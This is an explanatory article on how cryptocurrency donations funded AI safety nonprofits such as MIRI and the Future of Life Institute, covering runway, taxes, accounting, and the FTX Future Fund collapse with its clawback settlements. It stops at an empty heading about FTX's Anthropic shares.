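# Cryptocurrency windfalls and funding volatility for AI safety organizations

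## How a gift of cryptocurrency becomes an organization's budget

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Much of it is done by nonprofits that depend almost entirely on donations. Since 2014, several of them have received gifts of cryptocurrency, or of money that donors made from it, that were large relative to their annual spending. A cryptocurrency is a digital currency, with units called tokens, in which a network of computers rather than a bank tracks who owns what. Token prices can halve or double within months, but a nonprofit's staff expect the same pay every month in ordinary money.

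Two of the best-known recipients are the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, California, and the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns about the risks of powerful technologies and funds work on them through grants. Other organizations relied on the FTX Future Fund, a grantmaker that got its money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and collapsed with it in November 2022.

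Such organizations spend most of their money on staff. According to MIRI's *Independent Auditors' Report for 2025*, MIRI spent $7.7 million that year, including about $4.5 million, or 59%, on salaries, benefits and payroll taxes. In 2024, when MIRI spent less on contractors and almost nothing on advertising, the share was 76%. Staff costs are hard to cut quickly because an organization has to dismiss people to save on salaries, and researchers in a small field are slow to replace.

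AI safety organizations get their money from a few large grantmakers, from individual donors and from people who got rich from cryptocurrency. The main grantmaker is Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until 2025), funded mainly by Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* lists twelve donors who have each given at least $500,000. Five of them have cryptocurrency backgrounds: Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded Ethereum; Jed McCaleb, who developed the payment systems Ripple and Stellar; and three anonymous Ethereum investors, one of whom gave in 2026.

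### Reserves and runway

Reserves are the money an organization holds and is free to spend. Runway is how long it can operate on those reserves, which equals the reserves divided by its rate of spending.

An organization that spends $500,000 a month and holds $6 million in cash and $6 million in tokens has $12 million in reserves, or 24 months of runway. If the tokens halve in value, reserves fall to $9 million and runway to 18 months. If they double, reserves rise to $18 million and runway to 36 months. Each 10% change from the starting token price adds or removes a little over five weeks of runway.

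The arithmetic holds only if spending stays constant, and a windfall often changes it. Suppose the tokens double in price and the organization, now with $18 million, hires until it spends $9 million a year. It still has 24 months of runway. If the tokens then fall back to their old price before it has spent much, the original $12 million lasts only 16 months. The organization has lost a third of its runway because it made lasting commitments based on a temporary price.

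MIRI now has little exposure of this kind. At the end of 2025 it had about $11.95 million available for general spending within a year, enough for roughly 19 months at that year's rate of spending. Tokens made up less than 2% of its financial assets.

### Why donors give tokens rather than dollars

United States tax law treats cryptocurrency as property, so an owner who sells tokens at a profit owes capital gains tax. Donating the tokens to a public charity avoids this tax, and an owner who has held them for more than a year may generally deduct their full market value from taxable income. The charity can then sell the tokens tax-free.

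An early buyer who paid $10,000 for tokens now worth $1 million would owe $198,000 on a sale at the top federal rate of 20%, before any surtax or state tax, and would have $802,000 left to give. Donating the tokens directly would give the organization the whole $1 million. The donor's deduction for appreciated property usually cannot exceed 30% of their income in a single year, but they may carry the excess forward for five years.

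The tax advantage grows with the gain, so it is greatest when prices are high, when holders also feel richest. If a token has fallen below its purchase price, the advantage disappears, and the holder does better to wait, or to sell the token, claim the loss and give cash. Token giving therefore tends to rise and fall with the market. ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* reports that MIRI's contributions rose from $7.6 million in 2020 to $25.8 million in 2021, a boom year for cryptocurrency, then fell to $1.6 million in 2022, when prices crashed. Donors can smooth this a little with a donor-advised fund, an account at a sponsoring charity that holds donated money until the account's adviser recommends grants. They take the deduction when prices are high, and the grants can follow later.

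### From token to budget: the XRP gift of 2014

An early gift from McCaleb to MIRI shows most of the steps by which a donor's tokens become a researcher's salary. McCaleb had founded Mt. Gox, the first exchange between bitcoin and dollars, and then created Ripple, an online payments network whose token is XRP.

The donor first sends tokens to a digital wallet that the charity controls. No bank can reverse the payment if something goes wrong, so the charity must be ready to receive and safeguard that particular token. In late 2013, Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, decided to accept XRP as well as bitcoin and asked McCaleb for advice. McCaleb replied that he had been thinking of giving MIRI some XRP, according to CoinDesk's *Ripple Creator Donates $500k in XRP to Artificial Intelligence Research Charity*.

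The organization then values the gift by multiplying the number of tokens by the market price on the day they arrive. CoinDesk reported a gift to MIRI of roughly $500,000 when one XRP traded at around $0.02, which would make it about 25 million tokens. MIRI's *2013 in Review* (2014) lists the gift at $525,000 and counts it in the 2013 fundraising year, although MIRI announced it in January 2014. At the exchange rate on the day it arrived, the gift was MIRI's largest single donation to that point and equaled nine months of spending at the 2013 rate of about $702,000 a year.

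That figure exists only on paper until the organization liquidates the tokens, or sells them for ordinary money it can use to pay staff. MIRI (2014) explained that it held more XRP than made sense in a diversified portfolio, and invited its supporters to buy some. Muehlhauser told CoinDesk that MIRI was also converting part of the gift into dollars and bitcoin, and keeping "a significant chunk" as an investment. By March 27, 2014, MIRI had sold about a quarter of its XRP for around $227,000. At the average price of those sales, the whole holding would have been worth about $900,000, and MIRI thought it quite plausible that it would end up with $525,000 or more.

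How fast a charity can sell donated tokens depends on market depth, which is how many it can sell before the sale pushes the price down. Buyers offer to take a limited number of tokens near the current price. A large seller uses up those offers and has to accept lower ones, so price times quantity overstates what a large holding will bring in. Selling privately to supporters, as MIRI offered to do, keeps some of the tokens off the exchanges.

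McCaleb's own holding was the extreme case. He had held 9 billion of the roughly 100 billion XRP in existence, and in May 2014 he announced that he would sell his XRP. The announcement alone drove the price down by at least 40% on each of the three largest exchanges for the token, according to CoinDesk's *Price of Ripple Plummets as Co-Founder Plans 9 Billion XRP Selloff*. Bank Innovation (2014) reported a steeper fall, of 65% in 24 hours, to about $0.0035. At that price, three quarters of the gift, worth $375,000 at January's two cents, would have been worth about $66,000. It is unclear how much XRP MIRI still held by then. The price began to rise the following week, after Ripple Labs' chief executive, Chris Larsen, promised to give away 7 billion XRP of his own, according to CoinDesk's *Ripple Price Rebounds After CEO Pledges 7 Billion XRP Donation*.

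McCaleb then reportedly agreed to sell no more than $10,000 worth of XRP a week in the first year and $20,000 a week after that, according to *Jed McCaleb reportedly agrees to lock-up period for XRP sale* (Pick, 2014). At the first-year pace, a $500,000 gift would take fifty weeks to sell. The cap did not apply to MIRI, but it gives some idea of how little selling Ripple Labs wanted the market to absorb from the largest seller it was worried about. Market depth also changes over time. In the last quarter of 2018, McCaleb sold more than $36 million worth, according to The Block's *Ripple co-founder Jed McCaleb has sold over $175 million worth of XRP* (2020).

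It is uncertain how many dollars the first gift produced. MIRI's audited accounts begin with 2016, and an accountant only reviewed the 2014 books, which is a lighter check than an audit. The 2014 tax return does not separate XRP from other holdings. MIRI sold securities that year for $871,600 against a book cost of $1,000,929, a loss of $129,329, according to the filing data in Siviq's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*. These securities probably included XRP, because the return lists a noncash gift of $104,822 under miscellaneous securities, which matches a second XRP gift McCaleb made in 2014. MIRI's *2014 review* (2015) reports about $97,000 in investment income and gains for the year, excluding cryptocurrency, which suggests that the tokens caused the loss.

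The gift still helped MIRI hire mathematical researchers, as intended. Two joined in April 2014, a month before the crash. Muehlhauser later wrote that this one donation had let the research program move ahead sooner than he had planned.

### Accounting and restrictions

A charity records a gift of cryptocurrency as income at its value on the day of receipt, even if it will spend the money over several years. A big gift therefore produces a surplus in one year and, often, planned deficits in the years after.

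Under the older American accounting rule, MIRI carried tokens at their original value, wrote them down if the price fell, and could not record a price increase until it sold them. Since January 2025 it has followed a newer rule that values tokens at the market price on each reporting date. The switch added $201,261 to MIRI's opening net assets, because tokens on its books at $136,083 were worth about $337,000. Over the rest of 2025, MIRI recorded $131,059 of unrealized losses under the new rule. At the end of that year it held Stellar's token and a very small amount of bitcoin, but no XRP.

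Restricted gifts, which the recipient may spend only for a stated purpose or on a stated schedule, further complicate estimates of runway. MIRI ended 2024 with $15.2 million in net assets, about 24 months of spending at the 2025 rate. But donors had restricted $6.3 million of that, nearly all of it by time, and the unrestricted part would have lasted about 14 months. In 2025 the time restriction ended and MIRI moved the money into its unrestricted funds, which grew by $3 million as a result, even though total net assets fell by about the same amount. Looking only at the unrestricted funds would therefore give too favorable a picture of MIRI's income that year.

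### Falling prices, departing donors and clawbacks

An organization with a cryptocurrency windfall can lose money it was counting on if the token falls in value, the donor stops giving, or the organization has to pay the money back.

A fall in price affects only the tokens the organization still holds. Selling them removes that risk, along with any chance of profit from a rise.

Losing a donor makes an organization's existing reserves drain faster. If the organization in the earlier example received $3 million a year from one supporter, its $12 million would shrink by $3 million a year and last four years. Without that supporter, it would last two. McCaleb gave MIRI about $525,000 and then, in 2014, about $105,000. His case also shows why it is unwise to treat the risks of a price fall and a lost donor as independent. A donor whose fortune is in a token has less to give when the token crashes,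 and a charity that kept the same token has less in reserve at the same time.

The duty to return money comes mostly from bankruptcy law. When a company fails, its bankruptcy estate (the property used to pay its creditors) can recover certain payments the company made beforehand. This is called a clawback, and US law allows it under two main rules.

If an insolvent company paid a debt to one creditor in the 90 days before it filed for bankruptcy, and that creditor thereby got more than it would have received in a liquidation, the estate can demand the money back as a preferential payment and share it among all creditors. For insiders such as directors, the period is a year. Neither side needs to have done anything wrong. Because the rule applies to debts, a spontaneous gift generally falls outside it, but an installment of a grant that the company was legally bound to pay may fall within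 it.

The other rule, on fraudulent transfers, reaches back further, to two years under federal law and commonly four under the state laws that the estate may also use. The recipient need not have known of any fraud. The rule covers transfers the company made to hinder, delay or defraud its creditors, and transfers it made while insolvent for less than reasonably equivalent value. A gift from an insolvent company fits the second description almost by definition.

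A recipient can defend itself by proving that it took the money in good faith and gave value for it, but the defense protects it only up to the value it gave. A supplier that delivered computers at the market price can prove both. A charity can often prove good faith, but it gave the company nothing in return for a pure gift. A grantee might argue that its research was the value, but that is hard to prove when the research benefited the public and left the company's creditors no better off. In 1998 Congress created an exception for ordinary donations to charity, generally up to 15% of the donor's yearly income, but it covers individuals, not companies, and does not apply if the donor intended to defraud creditors.

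Even if the charity has already spent the money, the estate can claim an equal sum from its other funds. Employees can usually keep salaries they earned honestly, because they gave work in exchange. After FTX failed, grantees of its Future Fund faced claims under these rules. For the organization with $12 million in reserves, a successful claim for $3 million would cut runway from 24 months to 18, as much as if its tokens lost half their value. A charity can check a token's price every day, but it may wait years to learn whether an estate will sue.

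## Token gifts to MIRI and the Future of Life Institute

In 2017, three years after McCaleb's gift of XRP, rising token prices again brought MIRI large donations. In May an anonymous investor gave $1.01 million in ether (ETH), the token of the Ethereum network. In late December Vitalik Buterin gave ETH worth $763,970. This was the largest gift in MIRI's year-end fundraiser. MIRI reported that the fundraiser raised $2,504,625 from 358 donors, with 66% of the money in cryptocurrency.

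MIRI had asked for much less, with a highest target of $1.25 million. It had left large surprise gifts out of its estimates because it thought it "unwise to bank on unpredictable windfalls" (MIRI, 2017). It wanted to hire about ten research staff, mostly software engineers, over two years while keeping 18 months of runway. It expected to spend $2.8 million in 2018 and $3.5 million in 2019, up from about $1.9 million in 2017.

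With the extra money, MIRI spent just over $3.75 million in 2018, a third more than planned and above the projection for 2019. It added three research staff that year, including Edward Kmett, a well-known developer in the programming language Haskell. According to MIRI's review of 2018, it also hosted nine paid interns for about $170,000, ran eight recruiting workshops for computer scientists, spent about $300,000 on a new office and raised some salaries that were well below market rates. Much of this was one-off spending. MIRI hired more slowly than the money allowed, and by the time of the review it thought six to eight new researchers by the end of 2019 more likely than ten.

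### The fall in cryptocurrency giving, 2018–2019

Token prices were much lower by the next fundraiser, which raised $951,817. Only about 6% of that came from holders of cryptocurrency, according to MIRI's *Our 2018 Fundraiser Review*. Cryptocurrency giving fell from about $1.65 million to under $60,000. Other giving rose from about $0.85 million to $0.89 million, so the fall in cryptocurrency giving accounts for the whole drop in the total.

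This comparison slightly overstates how much of the fall cryptocurrency explains. The 2017 cryptocurrency figure included $300,000 in matching funds from three professional poker players, whereas most of the matching money in 2018 was in ordinary currency. If the $300,000 is counted as ordinary currency, cryptocurrency still explains more than four fifths of the fall.

The decline was smaller over the full year. MIRI raised just over $5.1 million in 2018, 12% less than in 2017, and the cryptocurrency share of contributions fell from 42% to 23%. That summer, MIRI (2018) announced a $1.02 million gift from a second anonymous Ethereum investor, based in Canada. The gift was separate from the year-end fundraiser and exceeded the fundraiser's total.

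In 2019 MIRI raised $601,120 against a target of $1 million. Some donors told MIRI that they were waiting for better ETH prices before giving again. That is direct evidence that token prices affected the timing of gifts, but MIRI's *Our 2019 Fundraiser Review* listed several other possible causes and did not claim to know their relative weight:

- MIRI had stopped publishing most of its research, and several donors disagreed with the policy or felt unable to judge the work.
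- A change in US tax law had led some supporters to adjust the size and timing of their gifts.
- The campaign included one matching scheme, compared with three the year before.
- MIRI had grown, so some donors may have thought that additional money would do less good there.
- MIRI had encouraged supporters to give sooner rather than later, which may have pulled donations forward into 2017 and 2018.

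Chance also played a part, because one to four large donors, many of them irregular, usually determine how much a MIRI fundraiser raises. In 2019, nobody gave more than $100,000. MIRI still entered 2020 with enough cash for 1.2 to 1.4 years.

### The 2021 gifts and the MKR schedule

In 2021, the anonymous investor from May 2017 donated again, giving MIRI 3,001 Maker (MKR) tokens, its largest donation up to that time. MKR is a governance token that lets holders vote on how to run MakerDAO, an Ethereum project that issues a stablecoin (a cryptocurrency meant to keep a steady value). MIRI sold the tokens for $15,592,829, or about $5,196 each, according to its *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin*.

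The donor allowed MIRI to spend at most $2.5 million of the gift in each calendar year from 2021 to 2024, and the remaining $5,592,829 became available in 2025. The cap did not apply to selling the tokens, so MIRI could sell them immediately and end its exposure to the price of MKR. The last installment probably makes up most of the $6.3 million in restricted funds that MIRI held at the end of 2024.

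MIRI spent between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2024. The $2.5 million allowance gave it dependable funding for four years, but covered only about a third to just under half of a year's costs.

MIRI unexpectedly received Buterin's second large gift, 1,050 ETH worth $4,378,159, in May 2021. The gift had no spending schedule and was enough to cover seven to ten months of MIRI's spending. Together, the two gifts were worth almost $20 million, enough to fund MIRI for 2.6 to 3.7 years.

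### Six years without a fundraiser

After the 2019 campaign, MIRI did not run another fundraiser until December 2025, partly because of the token gifts. Another reason was a 2020 grant of about $7.7 million from Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. The grant roughly equaled MIRI's spending that year, when its team was at its largest.

MIRI also needed less money than it had expected. It began to scale back its alignment research (technical work on making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend) in late 2020 and 2021, after concluding that the work was going too slowly. Its spending fell to $5.4 million in 2022, and MIRI (2024) projected $5.6 million for 2024. If it had kept spending at its 2020 level in 2022 and 2024 alone, it would have spent about $4.4 million more, roughly the size of Buterin's gift.

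MIRI expected to end 2024 with $16 million in reserves, just over two years of planned spending. Most of this was in a broad range of American and foreign stocks and bonds, which had done well that year.

MIRI aims to have at least two years of reserves. In late 2025 it expected to finish the year with $10 million, after spending about $7.1 million, and its median budget for 2026 was $8 million. Two years at that rate would cost $16 million, so MIRI (2025) set a fundraising target of $6 million to make up the difference.

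The campaign raised $1.8 million from about 350 donors and $1.6 million in matching funds from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grantmaker, for a total of $3.4 million. Cryptocurrency prices had been falling for much of the last quarter. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) suggests that this may have reduced giving from cryptocurrency holders, who had been generous in boom years. The evidence is weaker than for 2018, because MIRI gave no breakdown by type of donor. MIRI had also moved entirely from technical research to public communication and policy since its previous fundraiser, and did not know how many of its old supporters would keep giving.

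In January 2026 an anonymous donor offered $2.9 million to complete the $6 million goal. This donor may be the Ethereum investor whom MIRI lists as having given that year. Soon afterwards Dustin Moskovitz gave $10 million, almost three times what the whole December campaign had raised, including matching funds. The two gifts and the fundraiser roughly tripled MIRI's reserves, and the gifts meant that MIRI no longer needed the extra fundraising it had planned for 2026.

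### How FLI received half a billion dollars

Buterin funded his 2021 gift to MIRI by selling meme coins, tokens that people trade largely as a joke. Creators of several such coins had sent them to him unasked as a publicity stunt, assuming that he would never sell, according to *How effective altruists influenced Vitalik Buterin to donate*, a timeline on the Effective Altruism Forum. The creators of one, Shiba Inu (SHIB), sent about half of its entire supply to his public wallet. In May 2021 he began selling the coins and giving away the proceeds, including the 1,050 ETH for MIRI. He gave other tokens away unsold, including SHIB with a paper value of about $1 billion to CryptoRelief, a fund for Covid relief in India, and another large block to FLI.

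FLI was then a very small organization that had spent $468,809 in 2020 and reported no salaries. For 2021 it reported $665.9 million in noncash contributions, according to filing data from Intellispect, or about 1,400 times its spending the year before. FLI had never before raised more than $3.3 million in a year, so nearly all of this must have been Buterin's SHIB.

Buterin had expected that FLI could sell only $10 million to $25 million worth, because he doubted the market was deep enough for more. FLI realized roughly $500 million. Reports differ on whether that figure also includes CryptoRelief's proceeds, but FLI's tax filings are consistent with it covering FLI alone. FLI lost $123.6 million on asset sales in 2021, which would leave about $542 million of the booked value. It lost another $90 million on sales in 2022, and by the end of that year it had only $28,400 in digital assets.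 Some of the 2022 losses were probably on stocks and funds bought with the proceeds, so the tokens brought in between about $450 million and $540 million.

### Where the money went

Most of the money soon left FLI's accounts. The table uses figures from ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute* and, for 2025, from the Future of Life Institute's audited *Financial Statements*.

| Year | Contributions | Spending, including grants | Net assets at year end |
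|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $0.5 million | $0.5 million | $2.4 million |
| 2021 | $670.5 million | $16.1 million | $537.1 million |
| 2022 | $0.02 million | $379.0 million | $11.6 million |
| 2023 | $4.9 million | $16.3 million | $1.2 million |
| 2024 | $21.1 million | $17.4 million | $5.1 million |
| 2025 | $45.2 million | $46.2 million | $4.3 million |

In 2022, FLI made $372.7 million in grants and lost $150.8 million on investments, according to its *2023 financial statement*. About half of the grant money went to establish two related organizations. FLI gave $162.6 million to the Lightcone Foundation, a grantmaker with no employees whose four directors all sat on FLI's board, and $25 million to the Future of Life Foundation, which Lightcone exists to support. The recipients' filings date both grants to 2022, though Kindora's *Future of Life Institute* dates them to 2025.

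Some of the money went into a donor-advised fund. Lightcone paid $10 million to the Silicon Valley Community Foundation in 2022, according to Siviq's data from its tax return, which describes the arrangement as a donor-advised fund whose distributions Lightcone closely advises and monitors. FLI had sent the same charity $10 million in 2021 with an almost identical statement of purpose, so that transfer probably also went into a donor-advised fund. Under American accounting, such a transfer counts as a completed grant even if the fund has not yet distributed the money. FLI's $379 million of spending in 2022 is therefore a poor measure of how much reached outside projects that year.

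FLI's own balance sheet is equally misleading about its runway. Its $4.3 million of net assets at the end of 2025 would have covered less than five weeks of spending at that year's rate. But Lightcone gave it $45.2 million in 2025, 99% of FLI's revenue, and can presumably do so again. Lightcone held $147.7 million at the end of 2022, which would last FLI a little over three years at the 2025 rate, not counting investment returns or money held elsewhere. FLI calls these funds an endowment, but in 2025 it spent much faster than an endowment could sustain for long.

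FLI has done little to replace the money. In 2024 it received only $86,620 from donors other than related organizations, according to Siviq's data from that year's return.

### The 2026 dispute over political advocacy

In March 2026 Buterin objected to FLI's turn to political advocacy, and Anthony Aguirre, who heads FLI, replied. On its *Finances* page, FLI describes the 2021 gift as "unconditional" and credits it with helping to guarantee the institute's independence. It also states that Buterin has "no formal or informal role in our decision-making".

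FLI's accounts support Buterin's premise that the organization had changed. The Future of Life Institute's *Audited Financial Statements* show that it spent $1 million on marketing and communications in 2023 and $1.9 million in 2024. In 2025 it spent $5.8 million. It paid outside lobbyists nothing in 2021 and $277,827 in 2024. But FLI was already involved in advocacy in the year of the gift, when it employed a director of US and international policy and gave another nonprofit $120,000 for advocacy on the European Union's AI Act. Grants to other charities were still its largest expense in 2025, at $26.7 million, although some of its grantees also do advocacy.

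Buterin had no legal control over how FLI used the money. At the end of 2021, FLI classified all of its $537.1 million as free of donor restrictions. A donor in that position can criticize the recipient publicly or decline to give again, but declining has little effect on an organization that can operate for years on the first gift. Buterin's name still gives him some influence, because FLI runs the Vitalik Buterin Fellowships for AI safety researchers, which the Future of Life Institute's *2023 Annual Report* (2025) lists among its main grantmaking. The size of the gift made the problem worse, because Buterin thought he was giving FLI at most $25 million. He would have had more reason to settle the terms first if he had expected to give half a billion dollars.

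The MKR donor set terms, but they would not have prevented a similar dispute, because they limited how fast MIRI could spend the money but let it choose the purpose. About half of the gift was still locked in 2023, when MIRI turned from technical research to communication and policy. MIRI still had to consider what donors thought of the change because it would soon need new money. In 2024 it invited donations partly to find out whether its supporters would back the new strategy. FLI had much less need to consult donors because it had an endowment.

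## The FTX Future Fund and its collapse

MIRI and FLI could protect themselves from falling prices by selling their tokens soon after receiving them, but grantees of the FTX Future Fund had no such option. The Fund paid in ordinary money, but whether a grantee received a payment and could keep it depended on one cryptocurrency company.

FTX ran an exchange where customers deposited money and tokens to trade. Its co-founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had decided at 20 to earn as much as he could and give it away. He also controlled Alameda Research, a cryptocurrency hedge fund.

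In late February 2022, FTX's charitable arm launched the Future Fund to support projects that would improve humanity's long-term prospects, including work on AI safety. The Fund planned to give at least $100 million that year and thought it could give up to $1 billion (FTX Future Fund, 2022). It especially wanted to fund projects that could grow to spend tens or hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Most of its money came from Bankman-Fried, with large contributions from Caroline Ellison, Gary Wang and Nishad Singh. All three were executives at FTX or Alameda, so having four donors gave the Fund almost no protection if the business failed.

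The Fund did not disclose an endowment, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's summary of a Reuters report (ABI, 2023). Applicants could read how much it hoped to spend but could not work out how long its money would last.

### Where the money went

The Fund gave money through three channels. The table uses rounded figures from its mid-2022 update (FTX Future Fund, 2022). The AI figures for staff-led grants are the total minus the other two channels.

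| Channel | Grants and investments | Value | Classed as AI | Value of AI grants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regranting | 168 | $31 million | 60 | $11 million |
| Open call | 69 | $26 million | 15 | $5 million |
| Staff-led | 25 | $73 million | 1 | about $4 million |
| Total | 262 | $132 million | 76 | $20 million |

Through its regranting program, the Fund gave more than 100 regrantors budgets of $100,000 to a few million dollars each and let them choose recipients. Staff checked their choices mainly for possible harm and conflicts of interest, and usually answered within 72 hours. The Fund had set aside more than $100 million for a six-month trial. By mid-June, more than half of the regrantors had not made a grant.

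The open call lasted three weeks and drew over 1,700 proposals, of which the Fund accepted 4%. Staff chose the remaining grants themselves. These were few but large, including $15 million to Longview Philanthropy, another grantmaker.

AI accounted for 29% of the grants but only 15% of the money. The largest AI regrant that the Fund described was $5 million to Ought, a nonprofit building a research assistant called Elicit. The other 59 AI regrants averaged about $100,000. Through the open call, Lionel Levine's group at Cornell University received $1.5 million for alignment theory. AI Impacts, a research group, received up to $250,000 to repeat a survey of AI experts. The Fund's smaller grants included $37,500 to a single AI safety researcher and more than 20 grants of $3,000 to $20,000 to students, mostly for summer work on AI safety. Recipients like these probably had no reserves beyond the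 grant.

The Fund's speed also encouraged people to make commitments based on its promises. In one case outside AI, it approved a grant within 24 hours so that a law student could work on biosecurity instead of taking a job at a law firm. By September 2022, the Fund had committed more than $160 million in total.

Some accounts make FTX look like a far larger donor to AI safety than it was. *How FTX's Collapse Impacts AI* describes about $530 million going to AI organizations, but $500 million of that was FTX's investment in the AI company Anthropic. The Future Fund had earmarked the other $30 million for AI safety. After the bankruptcy, FTX's estate could sell its Anthropic shares to other investors without taking cash out of Anthropic. Grants had left FTX with nothing to sell, so the estate could recover that money only from the grantees.

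### The collapse in November 2022

FTX failed in less than two weeks. On November 2, CoinDesk reported that much of Alameda's wealth consisted of FTT, a token that FTX had created. On November 6, the head of Binance, a rival exchange, announced that Binance would sell its FTT. The token's price fell and customers rushed to withdraw their deposits. FTX stopped paying out withdrawals on November 8.

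The Future Fund's team resigned on November 10, although ABI dates the announcement to the following day. In their statement, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues wrote that they could no longer process grants and that the Fund would probably fail to honor many of its commitments. FTX filed for bankruptcy on November 11. Prosecutors accused Bankman-Fried of taking billions of dollars of customers' money to cover losses at Alameda, and a jury convicted him of fraud a year later.

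The Fund's published totals do not separate money sent from money promised, so it is unclear how much it left unpaid. ABI describes researchers at leading universities who never received promised grants, and others who were trying to repay grants before anyone ordered them to. At least 20 such researchers had grants of more than $100,000 each, and university projects had received over $13 million in total.

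### Lightcone's budget after FTX

The collapse also affected a larger organization, Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, two websites where much AI safety research appears. It is unrelated to FLI's Lightcone Foundation. In 2022 it received about $4 million in FTX grants, mostly for the websites and an office space in Berkeley.

FTX had also encouraged Lightcone Infrastructure to expand aggressively, according to the organization's late-2024 fundraising appeal, *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*. On November 4, 2022, a week before the bankruptcy filing, Lightcone completed its purchase of a Berkeley hotel, which it turned into a conference campus. The property cost $16.5 million and the renovation about $6 million.

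Oliver Habryka, who heads Lightcone, wrote that the organization had run out of money by early 2023, after paying for the renovation. It remained in deficit until about the third quarter of that year, and its annual budget fell from $8 million to $3 million. FTX was only one cause of its financial problems. Open Philanthropy also stopped funding Lightcone, and interest on the campus loan cost $1 million a year.

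Habryka had limited the damage earlier by steering Lightcone toward another lender for the property. In comments under the statement by Beckstead and colleagues, he explained that he had done so because he did not want a long-term relationship with FTX. He had heard that Bankman-Fried was dishonest, though nobody he spoke to expected large-scale fraud. He still accepted the grants, partly because he thought they would leave other funders with more money for other projects, and partly because he expected FTX to give Lightcone more freedom.

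### Replacement funding

Open Philanthropy was the obvious alternative for grantees who had lost Future Fund money, and it invited them to apply. But it also paused most new commitments in its program on the long-term future, which included AI safety, while it reconsidered how good a project had to be to deserve a grant. When it ended the pause in January 2023, it adopted a higher standard, partly because the loss of FTX left more projects competing for less money and partly because its own assets had shrunk during 2022. A project that had barely qualified before the collapse could therefore lose its grant and then fail to qualify for a replacement.

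Habryka asked Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund for money to return to FTX's creditors. Open Philanthropy declined, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave barely enough in its 2023 round to cover Lightcone's existing debts.

Buterin and McCaleb, who had also donated to MIRI, filled part of the gap by each giving Lightcone $1 million in 2023. Their money, like that of the funder Lightcone had lost, came from cryptocurrency, and it helped Lightcone survive.

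### Repayments and settlements

Grantees who had already received their money faced clawback claims from the bankruptcy estate. Their ability to repay depended largely on how much they had left.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit research group, was in an unusually good position because it had spent little of its FTX grant and other supporters were happy to fill the gap. In *Funding from FTX* (2022), ARC announced that it would set aside the entire $1.25 million and return it when it could do so responsibly. In the meantime, the grant did not extend ARC's runway, because money set aside for creditors could not be used to pay staff.

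The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which supports university research on threats to humanity's survival, announced that it had also returned all its FTX money in a settlement.

Effective Ventures, a pair of charities in Britain and the United States, paid the estate a much larger sum of $26.8 million. This equaled everything the charities had received from FTX in 2022, according to Civil Society's *Charity agrees to repay millions to failed US crypto platform's estate*. They housed projects in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. The American charity's interim chief executive said the money had either come from FTX or been set aside for the settlement with the original donor's support.

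Habryka questioned this total in *Habryka's quick takes* because Britain's charity regulator had recorded a return of only $4,246,503. The figures are consistent if the regulator counted only the British charity's payment. Subtracting that payment from $26,786,503 leaves $22.54 million, which matches the American charity's settlement of about $22.5 million in the court filings.

The estate also investigated the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit in San Francisco. In October 2023 the estate asked the bankruptcy court to help it obtain information about $6.5 million that the center had received, according to PYMNTS's *FTX Seeks Answers on Sam Bankman-Fried's Payment to AI Nonprofit*. The request was not a lawsuit, and it does not show that the center did anything wrong. It is unclear whether the center repaid any of the money.

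Lightcone's case went to court. Habryka wrote that Lightcone had spent or contractually committed almost all of its grants by the time FTX collapsed. Several lawyers advised him to wait before answering the estate's letters, advice he later thought was a mistake. Lightcone then offered about $700,000, a large part of its assets and cash, and the estate rejected the offer without a counteroffer.

The estate sued on May 13, 2024. The docket in PacerMonitor's *FTX Trading Ltd. et al v. Center for Applied Rationality et al* (2024) classifies the suit as a fraudulent transfer case and lists Lightcone and its legal parent, the Center for Applied Rationality, among the defendants. The estate sought about $5 million, made up of the grants and a $1 million deposit FTX had paid toward the hotel purchase. Habryka replied that Lightcone had never owned the deposit, which the company handling the sale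 still held. That company had tried to return it to North Dimension, an FTX affiliate, but everyone who could have arranged the transfer had left.

In July the defendants asked the court to dismiss the suit (Lever, 2024, *Nonprofit Wants Out Of 'Fatally Flawed' $5M FTX Suit*). They settled before a trial verdict. Lightcone paid $1.7 million, a little over two fifths of its grants, and spent a further 15% of the grant money on legal fees, for a total cost of about $2.3 million. The case also took up most of a year of Habryka's attention.

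Lightcone could not pay the settlement from its own reserves. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's parent organization and Jaan Tallinn, the fund's main donor, provided the $1.7 million as an advance on future donations. In return, Tallinn expected to pay only half of what the fund's advisers recommended for Lightcone until the withheld half reached $1.29 million, which would take about $2.6 million in recommendations.

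### Whether grantees owed the money back

ARC argued that its grant "morally (if not legally) belongs to FTX customers or creditors". On this view, they have a better claim to the money even if the grantee did nothing wrong, just as the owner of stolen property has a better claim to it than someone who unknowingly received it.

A critic who replied to Habryka extended this argument to money that grantees had already spent, since the charity had at least got some work done with it, while the customers had received nothing in exchange. The critic also worried that if the law protected gifts made in a company's last few months, the owner of a failing business could give its remaining money to favorite causes before creditors could claim it. Lightcone received all of its FTX payments within about seven months of 2022.

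Habryka answered that he would probably have returned the money if Lightcone had been able to. By the time anyone knew of the fraud, the money had been spent on the work that FTX wanted to support. Repayment would have to come from other donors or from the budget for current work, so people who had no part in the fraud would bear the cost. ARC accepted that deciding whether to return the money was harder for organizations that had already spent it, especially if they had started projects they would not have attempted without FTX.

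Grantees who had already spent the money had a good reason to delay repayment, but a weaker reason to owe nothing. Lightcone eventually paid a substantial sum, although only by giving up future donations. Full repayment could have been a much heavier burden for a student who had lived on a small grant for a summer, and the estate would have gained almost nothing from pursuing it.

Habryka also thought Congress should extend the 1998 protection for individuals' charitable gifts to cover gifts from companies and foundations. His critic pointed out that the exception for intentional fraud would still have left FTX's grantees exposed.

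### The Anthropic shares and the repayment of customers

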